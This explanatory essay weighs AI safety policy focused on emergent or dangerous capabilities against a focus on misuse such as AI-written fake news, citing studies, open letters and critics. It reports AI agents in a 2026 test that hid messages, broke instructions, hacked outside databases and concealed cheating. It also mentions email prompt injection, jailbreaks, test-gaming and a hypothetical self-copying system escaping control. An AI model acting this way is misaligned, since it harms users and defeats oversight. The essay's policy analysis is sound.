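# Should AI Safety Policy Focus on Emergent Capabilities or on Misuse Such as Fake News?

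## What the question means and how it arose

AI safety policy consists of the laws, standards and company rules meant to stop AI systems from doing harm. Researchers disagree about which harms to prioritize. In August 2024, computer scientists in Darmstadt and Bath announced that they had found no evidence of the dangerous abilities many people feared in large AI models, and advised their field to study risks such as fake news instead. Researchers who study catastrophic risk respond that a dangerous ability needs attention before it does harm, because afterwards may be too late.

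A third group wants governments to deal with both at once. Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts: whether new abilities appear without warning, whether AI systems do harm that nobody asked for, how much damage AI-made fake news does, and whether worry about one risk takes attention, money or legislation away from another.

### How a language model works

The dispute is mostly about language models, which are AI systems that developers train to predict text and that can then answer questions, write, code and, with the right tools, act. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). An algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts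 the weights slightly so that the model would give that word a higher probability next time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the first stage of this work, pre-training. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to process billions or trillions of examples. It produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. If asked a question, the model may well respond with a list of further questions, because exam papers list questions in this way.

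Instruction tuning deals with this problem. Developers train the model further on examples of instructions paired with good responses, and it then tends to follow instructions for tasks outside the examples too. Many developers also train the model on human ratings, rewarding it for responses that people prefer.

Prompting, by contrast, does not change the model's weights. A prompt is the input a user gives the finished model. It can be a bare instruction or include a few worked examples. For instance, a prompt might contain two film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", followed by a third for the model to label. Researchers call this in-context learning. It matters to the dispute because, according to the University of Bath (2024), the Darmstadt and Bath team used it to explain abilities that other researchers had attributed to something deeper.

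A product such as ChatGPT combines one or more models with other software, like filters and web access. An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a browser or a memory, to pursue a goal through many steps with little human supervision.

Scaling means training models with more computation, more parameters and more text. To measure its effect, researchers track the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The value of −ln *p* is 0.69 for a word given a probability of one half, 4.6 for a word given one in a hundred, and zero for a word predicted with certainty. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that loss follows predictable curves, called scaling laws, across more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore estimate a large model's loss from the losses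 of smaller ones. The discussion of "emergence" starts from the fact that the loss does not directly show which tasks the model will be able to do.

Model size also matters less than it once did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress since January 2025 has come increasingly from the later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

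### Emergent, dangerous, misused, misaligned

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a chart of test scores against training computation, the line stays flat at chance level and then rises steeply past some threshold. One of their examples is unscrambling the letters of a word. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability just by extending the line from the smaller models. The idea goes back to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson about how changes in quantity become changes in kind. Wei and colleagues add that the threshold is not fixed, since a smaller model with better training data may also acquire the ability.

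In public debate, people use "emergent" more loosely, for any ability that surprises developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the similar-sounding term "emerging risks" differently, for risks that arise at the frontier of what AI systems can do.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause mass harm, whether through misuse, through a system that pursues the wrong goal, or by accident. The definition does not depend on how the ability arose. Three-digit addition is on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, but it is not dangerous. An ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen would be dangerous even if every developer had predicted it years in advance. People on both sides confuse emergent capabilities with dangerous ones, which causes problems because evidence about whether abilities appear suddenly does not by itself show whether they are dangerous.

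Misuse means using an AI system to cause harm intentionally. The standard example is fake news, which is false content presented as news. Researchers call false content disinformation when it is meant to deceive, and misinformation when it isn't or when the intent is unknown, so strictly only disinformation counts as misuse.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, got exactly what he had specified, and then could not eat. Malfunction is broader and covers any failure of a system to work as its developer or user intended. For example, a chatbot that gets a fact wrong has malfunctioned without pursuing anything.

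Terms for the size of a harm are also used inconsistently. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, for example more than a million deaths, though authors set different thresholds. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Swoboda and colleagues find that writers on both sides mix these terms. They cite Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice of concern, who used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they were synonyms, and Aidan Gomez, a critic, who did much the same with "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". They propose using "existential" only for extinction. When someone claims that "existential risk is speculative", it may therefore be unclear whether they also mean to dismiss a disaster that kills a great many people but that humanity survives.

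### Two distinctions inside one question

The choice between "emergent capabilities" and "misuse" mixes up two separate distinctions: whether a person intends the harm, and whether the harm is limited or catastrophic. Both appear in the UK Government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Together, the two distinctions give four possible combinations.

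| | Limited harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| **A person intends the harm** | A fake news site with AI-written stories | A biological or chemical weapon made with AI help |
| **Nobody intends the harm** | Wrong medical advice from a chatbot | An AI system that escapes human control |

The fake news and fraud that the Darmstadt and Bath researchers spoke of belong in the top left cell. Wrong medical advice is a malfunction, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists it as one, along with invented facts and faulty code. The bottom right cell is for loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

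"Misuse" covers the whole top row, including both the weapon and the fake news site. Somebody who wants policy to focus on misuse has therefore not specified a scale of harm, and could consistently spend the entire budget on preventing biological weapons. "Emergent capabilities" describes how an ability arises, so it doesn't match a row or a column, and an ability that arises this way can contribute to harm in any of the four cells.

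An ability that nobody set out to create can make misuse possible. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 case in which researchers showed how easily they could repurpose an AI system built to design medicines. It produced thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than known agents. The capability came first, as a by-product of a useful one, and made the possible misuse feasible, although the system was not a language model and the case does not require a sudden jump in ability. The governments at Bletchley likewise traced the risks of misuse and of lost control partly to capabilities that people do not fully understand and so find "hard to predict".

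Much of the disagreement is thus between the columns, although the usual wording suggests it is about intent. People who urge attention to present harms mostly mean the left column, including harms that nobody intends, such as biased decisions. People who urge attention to dangerous capabilities mostly mean the right column, and many of them worry about terrorists as well as AI systems that disobey. They can still disagree among themselves, since a rule that keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data helps with the weapon but does little about an agent that resists shutdown.

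The grid is only a rough tool. Scale is a matter of degree, and enough fake news sites might together do more harm than any one of them. Intent can also be partial, since a user might ask an agent to commit a small fraud and the agent might do far more damage than the user wanted. Some harms don't fit the grid well, such as lost jobs or weaker critical thinking caused by wide adoption of AI, where nobody means harm and no system has failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts these in a third class, "systemic risks", alongside malicious use and malfunctions. Swoboda and colleagues instead describe two pathways to extinction, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI systems with goals that go against human interests, so they group a terrorist's weapon with a laboratory accident.

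### How the dispute arose

The argument reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories wanted developers to step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", and the letter brought emergence into the policy debate as a reason for alarm.

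The same letter also contains the opposite worry. The signatories asked, "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" before asking about automated jobs and lost control of civilisation. The measures they wanted included oversight of large pools of computing power, which is aimed at future systems, and watermarks to tell real content from synthetic, which would help against fake news now. The first footnote lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, directly before Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

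That did not win over the critics. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, replied with its own letter. Its central demand, quoted in Just Security's *Weighing the Risks*, a survey of the debate from that summer, was to focus on "the very real and very present exploitative practices" of the companies that build AI systems. On 15 May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to the pause letter and to public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. They urged readers to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science" and to attend to today's problems.

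Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it; Meta's leaders did not. The statement does not mention emergence or specify whether extinction would come from misuse or misalignment. The organisers explained its brevity in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023): "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks". In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks and asked governments and industry to confront the threat to human existence as well.

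In June the journal *Nature* took the other side in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a critical reply of 22 July, quotes the headline. By October some campaigners were trying to reconcile the two sides. The Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a joint letter supporting three American policies meant to address current and future harms together.

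The first AI Safety Summit followed on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union agreed on the declaration, which refers to deliberate and unintentional harm. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that advanced systems may amplify the risk of disinformation.

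On 12 August 2024, TU Darmstadt's *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* announced the study behind the advice on fake news. The researchers plainly had the previous year's debate in mind. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, the co-author in Bath, named the Bletchley summit as an occasion where people had discussed the fear of unpredictable abilities.

The calls for restraint grew stronger. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. It has collected more than 134,000 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter. In the summer and autumn of 2026, a series of incidents with AI agents and new public warnings revived the argument.

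## The case for putting misuse first

The Darmstadt and Bath researchers arrive at their advice about fake news through a theory of how language models work. Harish Tayyar Madabushi in Bath and Iryna Gurevych in Darmstadt led the study. In steps, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The abilities that seem to emerge in large language models, apart from skill with language itself, come from in-context learning, memory and linguistic proficiency.
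2. A model that works this way does what its prompt asks. It has no latent hazardous abilities, meaning dangerous skills that lie hidden in the model and that it might use unprompted.
3. Language models therefore pose no existential threat, and making them bigger is unlikely to change that.
4. Meanwhile, anybody can already use them to write fluent fake news and scams at almost no cost.
5. Worry about existential threats diverts attention from these problems.
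6. So it would be premature to regulate for existential threats, and policy and research should turn to fake news, fraud and similar misuse.

The two universities presented the results with different degrees of confidence. The University of Bath announced that language models "remain inherently controllable, predictable and safe", and Tayyar Madabushi drew the conclusion about regulation. In TU Darmstadt's announcement, Gurevych said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". She recommended what researchers should study next and did not rule out any law.

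### How the study tries to isolate in-context learning

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), in a team led by Gurevych and Tayyar Madabushi, begin by criticizing tests that put worked examples in the prompt. They argue that a good score on such a test shows only what a model can do after being shown how. They point to earlier experiments in which models followed their examples even when the labels were reversed. For instance, if a prompt labeled good film reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive", the model would label a new rave review "negative". The score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

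Instruction-tuned models do well even without examples in the prompt, so removing the examples doesn't settle the matter. The usual explanation is that large models have some ability to reason and that instruction tuning lets people use it. Lu and colleagues propose instead that instruction tuning teaches a model to turn a bare request into something like a prompt with examples, which it then handles by in-context learning. In their example, a model asked "What is 920214 × 2939?" would treat the question roughly as if several worked long multiplications came before it. They call this "implicit" in-context learning. They don't claim that a model literally composes such examples, and they leave the underlying mechanism to future work.

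There are then four ways to test a model, and only one of them excludes both kinds of in-context learning.

| | No examples in the prompt | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | Neither kind | Explicit in-context learning |
| **Instruction-tuned model** | Implicit in-context learning | Both kinds |

The argument is that a large enough base model should show an ability without examples if the ability really belongs to the model. Lu and colleagues report finding no emergent reasoning abilities under those conditions. The available figures come from a reader's summary of the 2023 preprint on an online forum, which lists 18 models with between 60 million and 175 billion parameters, 22 tasks and more than 1,000 experiments. Earlier researchers had classed 14 of the tasks as emergent, but only 2 of those still looked emergent after the team allowed for in-context learning and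 other biasing factors. Bath's announcement of the 2024 version mentions "thousands of experiments", so the final counts may be higher.

A base model that fails a task without examples may lack the ability, or the prompt may not have brought it out. For example, if the model continues an exam question with more questions, it is unclear whether it could have solved the first.

The team ran another experiment to test their theory against the usual one. They gave tasks without examples to FlanT5, an instruction-tuned model, and tasks with examples to a GPT model without instruction tuning. They argue that two such different models would be unlikely to succeed at the same tasks if each relied on its own emergent reasoning, but that their successes should overlap if both relied on in-context learning. The tasks they could solve did overlap significantly.

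That is decent evidence that the two models have something in common. It isn't decisive, because the lists would also overlap if some tasks were just easier for any model. The team's supporting arguments seem weaker. The team says that a model with real reasoning abilities would not invent facts or need carefully worded prompts. But people can reason and still misremember things and misread badly worded questions.

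The experiments also cover an early generation of systems. Lu and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, which they describe as ChatGPT's underlying model without the ability to chat. They could not test GPT-4 because its base version was unavailable, but they expected the findings to hold for it because it also hallucinated and contradicted itself. They thought greater size alone was unlikely to produce emergent reasoning. Newer models, which have had more training after the first stage, cast doubt on that forecast.

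### Does "depends on the prompt" mean "safe"?

Even if in-context learning explains the surprising abilities, as the team claims, it takes a further argument to show that the models are safe. That argument is the weakest part of the case.

On the forum where the preprint summary appeared, Tayyar Madabushi used an example to explain what he means by an inherent ability. If researchers trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it might become very good at this. The model would have the computational capability for that task, he wrote, but nobody should infer that it had developed reasoning abilities beyond its training. This is a fair point about how far a skill extends, but a narrow skill can still be dangerous, as with the drug-design system that generated candidate chemical weapons without needing a general ability to reason.

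Another forum user thought that the study, if correct, made the situation more worrying. Abilities that depend on prompting are easy to reach because people only need to find the right words, not train a new model. If prompting accounts for most of the surprises so far, more experiments with prompts will probably reveal further abilities in models that people already use. The user added that AI systems can also prompt themselves and each other, so whatever control prompts provide is not limited to humans.

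Tayyar Madabushi replied that the paper addresses one particular fear, that models can plan and reason independently of what their prompts require. He said the team had found no evidence of this, and that other concerns, such as fake news and spam emails, remained. He agreed that the abilities depend on prompts. In his view, this means they are not really emergent, and the same will be true of any new task that models turn out to solve. He also said that in-context learning grows predictably stronger with scale, so it gives no reason to expect "unknowable" abilities such as deception or planning.

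This answers the worry about a model that acts on its own initiative, but the other user didn't have that worry and agreed that models won't "wake up on their own." It doesn't answer the worry about a person who discovers a dangerous prompt. And if every newly solved task counts in advance as not emergent, it seems that only a base model that succeeds without examples could count against the theory. Predictable growth is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a smooth curve for in-context learning, like one for a model's loss, may not show which tasks the model will be able to do.

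The exchange touched on a technical report about language models that deceived their users when put under pressure. Tayyar Madabushi attributed this to careful prompt engineering, which in-context learning makes possible, and not to an active attempt to deceive. He may well be right, but the mechanism makes little difference to the users. Someone who has never heard of prompt engineering could also put a model under similar pressure by accident.

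"Predictable" is the hardest of Bath's three adjectives to defend, and some of the evidence against it comes from a critic on the same side. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AI systems that perform extremely well and then fail, often unexpectedly. In one of her examples, researchers at Apple took an arithmetic problem about a boy picking kiwis and added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Changes like this made several models do dramatically worse. She also asks why a cleverly worded prompt can so easily get around a system's extensive training in refusing dangerous requests. If people can control a model through prompts, they can also use prompts to undo the developer's precautions.

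If a model reliably does what its prompt asks, whoever writes the prompt controls it, whether that person is a nurse checking a dose or someone planning a poisoning. An ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen would be perfectly controllable in the study's sense, because the model would use it only on request. So even if every experiment holds up, the study bears mainly on the fear that AI systems will escape human control, and doesn't reduce the danger from people who intend a catastrophe.

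In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, a blog post for policymakers, Tayyar Madabushi also limits his claim to language models. He says a completely different technology might present an existential risk one day, though he sees no current sign that this is likely or even possible.

### What to do about fake news

The same post contains his fullest account of the present danger. People have long tended to see well-written text as more true or valid. Language models now let everybody write fluently, which he thinks is worth celebrating, especially for people who have to write in a language that isn't their own, so he opposes dismissing or banning the models outright. But bad actors can also use them to write fake news in perfect English, quickly and at almost no cost, and he says the threat to democratic systems "cannot be overstated".

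That last claim is stronger than the reasons he gives for it. Low cost explains why there might be more fake news, but a false story does harm only if people see it and act on it, which has to be measured separately.

Tayyar Madabushi makes two proposals. One is for social media platforms to limit the spread of misinformation, for example by making posts less visible unless verified sources support them. He calls such methods urgently needed, but concedes that they raise difficulties about free speech and how markets work. He therefore wants to start with his other proposal, which is to make the public aware that fluent writing is no longer a sign of authority. For example, a well-written email may be a scam, and a student may have used a language model to polish an essay. He compares the change to the arrival of the typewriter, which made good handwriting less important.

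The visibility rule has a practical advantage he doesn't mention, which is that a platform could apply it without working out whether a person or a machine wrote the post. It would therefore catch lies written by people as well. But the free-speech problem is serious. Somebody has to decide which sources count as verified, and a witness who posts the first account of a factory fire has no source except what they saw, while a fake news site can cite plenty of other fake news sites. Awareness campaigns avoid this problem, but people who learn to distrust fluent text may come to distrust accurate text too.

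Neither measure puts any obligation on AI developers, and Tayyar Madabushi says the problem calls for policy changes "beyond the realm of AI alone". It's not obvious, then, that a law on dangerous AI capabilities would get in the way of either one. The argument therefore depends heavily on his claim about diversion, which he states more strongly in one place than in another. In the University of Bath's announcement, he says that the narrative of AI as a threat to humanity "diverts attention from the genuine issues", while in the blog post he says only that a focus on unproven dangers "could" do so. Whether it does is an empirical question that his experiments on language models can't settle.

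### Critics who don't need the study

Many people who want policy to focus on present harms have no particular theory of in-context learning, and their arguments do not depend on the Darmstadt and Bath study being right.

Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper replied to the pause letter in a statement published by her organisation, the DAIR Institute (2023). They listed three harms that the letter left out: exploited workers and "massive data theft", an explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They supported the letter's request for watermarks, but thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems can do and shifted responsibility away from the people who build them. They wanted regulation that would require companies to disclose their training data and model architectures and to make clear when people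 are looking at synthetic media. It would also hold builders accountable for what their products generate. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering the systems' outputs.

Most of this isn't misuse in the strict sense. When a company trains a model on an artist's pictures without permission, nobody is using the system for a purpose its maker didn't intend. Tayyar Madabushi worries about users with bad intentions, while Gebru and her co-authors object to the ordinary business of AI companies. They would also disagree about the harm done by the fear of extinction. Tayyar Madabushi complains that it holds back "widespread adoption and development" of the technology, but the DAIR statement gives little reason to regret that. A government that took advice from both would still have to choose between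 helping the technology spread and restraining the firms that sell it.

According to Swoboda and colleagues, Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch argues that policymakers should prioritise established problems, such as amplified misinformation, biased data and outputs, and the erosion of privacy, over speculative risks. Gebru went further at the RightsCon conference in June 2023, describing the extinction narrative as a diversion tactic by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. She also questioned the credibility of those who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.

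*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argues that talk of an AI doomsday might do damage in two ways. First, the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the arguments for regulating them. Second, it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told the journal that letters from industry leaders limit who counts as an expert. The editorial also warns that an arms race in military AI is already under way and could lead to catastrophic conflict. It concludes, as quoted by Price and Connelly, that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

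The same complaint came back in the autumn of 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. An essay in Prospect criticises reporters for treating industry insiders as the natural experts on the industry's dangers. In it, the linguist Emily Bender says critical voices are either ignored or relegated to the "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries that rules for "a future fantasy" would make governments "lose sight of where the real power lies".

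An executive's stake in a claim is a reason to discount his testimony, but the claim may still be true, and some of the people who make it have nothing to sell. The critics have a stronger argument when they question how much anyone knows about the danger and how soon it might arrive. In an April 2024 interview with *El País*, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell called the prospect of AI destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues more generally that the unknowns multiply so quickly the further ahead one looks that planning around distant scenarios becomes impractical.

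In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. If the industry leaders who signed the statement really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they said, those leaders should have shut down their data centres at once and handed everything over to governments. The leaders hadn't done so, and the three writers doubted that most signatories thought the threat was so close. Their argument is a good one against anybody who claims the danger is imminent and carries on as before. It has less force against someone who expects the danger in ten years and thinks the safeguards will take ten years to build.

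BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) raises a further worry, that misinformation and lost privacy look trivial next to human extinction even though they have real consequences. On this view, extinction outweighs any other harm because of its scale, before anyone has asked how likely it is.

Mitchell adds in her 2026 essay that the metaphor people choose for AI affects the laws they want. Regulators who see AI as a tool might treat its applications like new medical devices or car designs. Those who see it as an agent that may go "rogue" will want more aggressive measures, such as limits on the computing power used in training. She prefers to see language models as a cultural technology, closer to a library than to a person. Her case for attending to the present rests partly on how unreliable current systems are, so it differs considerably from the one in Bath's announcement.

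A milder version of the argument concerns only how to divide effort, and it does not require claiming that catastrophe is impossible. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, published in 2025, recommends that policymakers with limited resources spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, but says they also need to understand the existential threat.

### Misuse on a catastrophic scale

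In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. The incident made it harder to dismiss talk of AI systems that misbehave. That autumn, two writers in Breakthrough Journal still argued that policy should focus on human misuse. Both describe themselves as sceptics of apocalyptic claims about technology, and neither claims expertise in AI.

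They accept that the agents communicated secretly through message boards, violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. But they see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, which taught the agents to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and virtually unlimited computing budgets in a poorly secured test environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. Human hackers have used the same methods for decades.

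The two writers also call misalignment "incoherent". People describe a model as misaligned when it follows instructions, for example to make a bioweapon, and also when it doesn't, for example when it hacks a website instead of solving the problem it was given. There is also no single human will for a model to be aligned with. Most people would want a model programmed not to kill anyone, yet armies are building autonomous weapons to kill people.

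The charge of incoherence seems too strong. In the bioweapon case, the model does what its user wants but presumably not what its developer wants, and in the hacking case it may do what neither wants. Anyone who uses the word has to specify whose intentions they mean, and many don't. Once they do, the two cases are quite easy to distinguish, and most researchers would class the first as misuse.

The essay finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. It says that every high-profile incident involved models in training, in settings designed to test their limits, and compares these to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to extremes to learn when it will fail. The comparison works when a test stays on the test site, but by the essay's own account, the agents got into someone else's databases.

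The Breakthrough Journal essay therefore concludes that the fixation on misaligned agents has diverted time and attention from the "far more obvious" risk of how people might use and misuse these tools. Software doesn't have to be autonomous, let alone self-aware, to do terrible damage. The essay argues that this damage could be large, and it objects to human extinction as the standard for judging AI safety. Its example is a 2025 RAND study of ways AI might cause extinction. As the essay describes it, the researchers ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everybody, though perhaps enough to kill billions. An analyst who looks only for extinction would set that scenario aside.

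They worry about misuse by governments, non-state actors and criminals, and the familiar catastrophes they list include the use of nuclear and biological weapons with AI's help. These concerns are very different from Tayyar Madabushi's focus on fake news and fraud, and rather similar to those of many researchers who study dangerous capabilities.

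## The case for putting dangerous capabilities first

Researchers who want policy to focus on dangerous capabilities also worry about deliberate misuse. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine abilities that developers should test for. Seven would obviously help a criminal or a hostile government: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning and building new AI systems. The other two, a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested and its ability to spread copies of itself, matter more if the model has goals of its own.

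"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. Developers then don't need to guess whether the first disaster will come from a terrorist or from a misaligned system.

They use "extreme" to mean damage such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, but they also count "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse", so fake news could be an extreme risk if it did enough damage. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) put highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to each reader, on the same short list as new biological weapons. They say that the risks from current AI systems need urgent attention and that their proposals should complement that work. These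 researchers dispute the idea that policy should wait until a harm shows up in the statistics, most strongly for the largest harms.

### Why rules about uses may not be enough

Many AI laws and proposals regulate particular uses, such as policing or running a power station. Anderljung and colleagues think this leaves a gap for frontier AI, which they define as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They attribute the gap to unexpected capabilities, the difficulty of keeping a released model safe, and how quickly models spread.

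Models can have unexpected capabilities because training them to predict text produces many skills at once, and nobody can test for all of them. Anderljung and colleagues cite the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues described, while noting that other researchers dispute them. But much of their evidence doesn't involve a sudden jump during training. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step made it much better at some problems. Customers can also train a model further on their own data, and a model can do more when it has a calculator and a search engine. An ability can therefore appear after release, sometimes without any change to the model.

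Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways round the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading it sends the owner's private data to a stranger. Many abilities have both useful and harmful applications. A company might use a model to write a staff newsletter while a propagandist uses the same skill to write disinformation. The developer cannot tell these uses apart during training.

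Models also spread quickly. In 2023 the most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. That February, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for access to its weights. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Researchers at Stanford University then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT.

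The three problems are worse in combination. A developer might release a model without knowing everything it can do, and by the time somebody discovers a dangerous ability, criminals may have their own copies. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want governments to act both before and after release. They propose safety standards, registration and reporting requirements for developers, and a way to enforce them, possibly including licences. Developers would have to test for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders examine their models and keep monitoring them in use. Shevlane and colleagues add that developers should delay or pause training if test results are bad enough, and should release models in stages.

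There are some good reasons to be wary of these proposals. Several people who wrote them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and large companies can afford licensing more easily than small rivals. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warn about overregulation, and they conceded in 2023 that existing models did not yet seem to have the capabilities they feared.

The tests carry risks of their own. Shevlane and colleagues point out that someone could teach a model a dangerous skill using the dataset meant to test for it. Developers might also train their models to pass the tests without making them safer, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pass emissions tests.

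### Severity, irreversibility and lead time

The argument from severity relies on risk analysts' distinction between how likely an event is and how bad it would be. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that people tend to dismiss unlikely events as unrealistic, but that an unlikely event with terrible consequences can be as worrying as a likely one with mild consequences. In a 2022 survey that Shevlane and colleagues cite, 36% of AI researchers thought AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

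One very large loss may also do more damage than many small ones that add up to the same amount. When fraudsters rob a hundred thousand people over ten years, the banks, courts and hospitals are still there to help. A pandemic that kills a million people in a few months could overwhelm the institutions that would normally organise the recovery.

The argument from irreversibility runs roughly like this:

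1. Societies usually make new technologies safer by letting things go wrong and then fixing them.
2. This only works if people can survive the mistakes and undo most of the damage.
3. Some mistakes with AI may be impossible to undo.
4. For those mistakes, governments have to act on other evidence, such as tests of what a model can do, because the first clear proof could be the disaster itself.

One version of step 3 is already true, since a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. The more frightening version involves autonomous systems. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) describes how a future system with undesirable goals might copy itself across servers around the world, as computer worms do, and win the trust of influential people. If it did this skillfully enough, humans might be unable to stop it.

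This second version is still hypothetical. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, current systems lack the capabilities for it. It would require a system that could undermine human control and tended to use that ability harmfully, and people would have to deploy that system where it had the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and some consider it implausible.

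Acting early can also do damage that is hard to undo. The same report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A bad law can last for decades, but a legislature can still repeal it, whereas it can't undo a pandemic or the theft of a model.

Lead time is probably the most practical of the three reasons. Bengio and colleagues note that climate change took decades to acknowledge and confront, and warn that with AI "decades could be too long". They estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety, and ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Regulators also need to hire people who understand the models, and auditors need methods that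 work. As a made-up example, if all this takes five years and the first model able to help a novice make a pathogen is four years away, a government that starts now will be a year late, and one that waits for the model to appear will be five years late.

In February 2026, Bengio still called the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge" (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

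Bengio and colleagues claim that being unprepared does far more harm than preparing too soon. That seems right for measures such as hiring competent regulators, who would be useful whichever danger arrived. It is less clearly right for detailed rules. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested initially deciding which models to regulate by the amount of computation used to train them, with 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold. They knew this was crude and said the scope should change over time. More of the progress now comes from the later stages of training, so a rule based only on the first stage could miss a dangerous model.

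### A worked example of expected loss

Expected loss is the severity of a loss multiplied by its probability. It is the average yearly loss if the same conditions continued for a very long time. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose AI-assisted fraud and fake news are certain to cost a country $5 billion every year. Suppose also that a catastrophe involving AI would cost $1 trillion, but nobody knows how likely it is.

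| Chance of the catastrophe each year | Expected loss per year | Compared with fraud and fake news |
|---|---|---|
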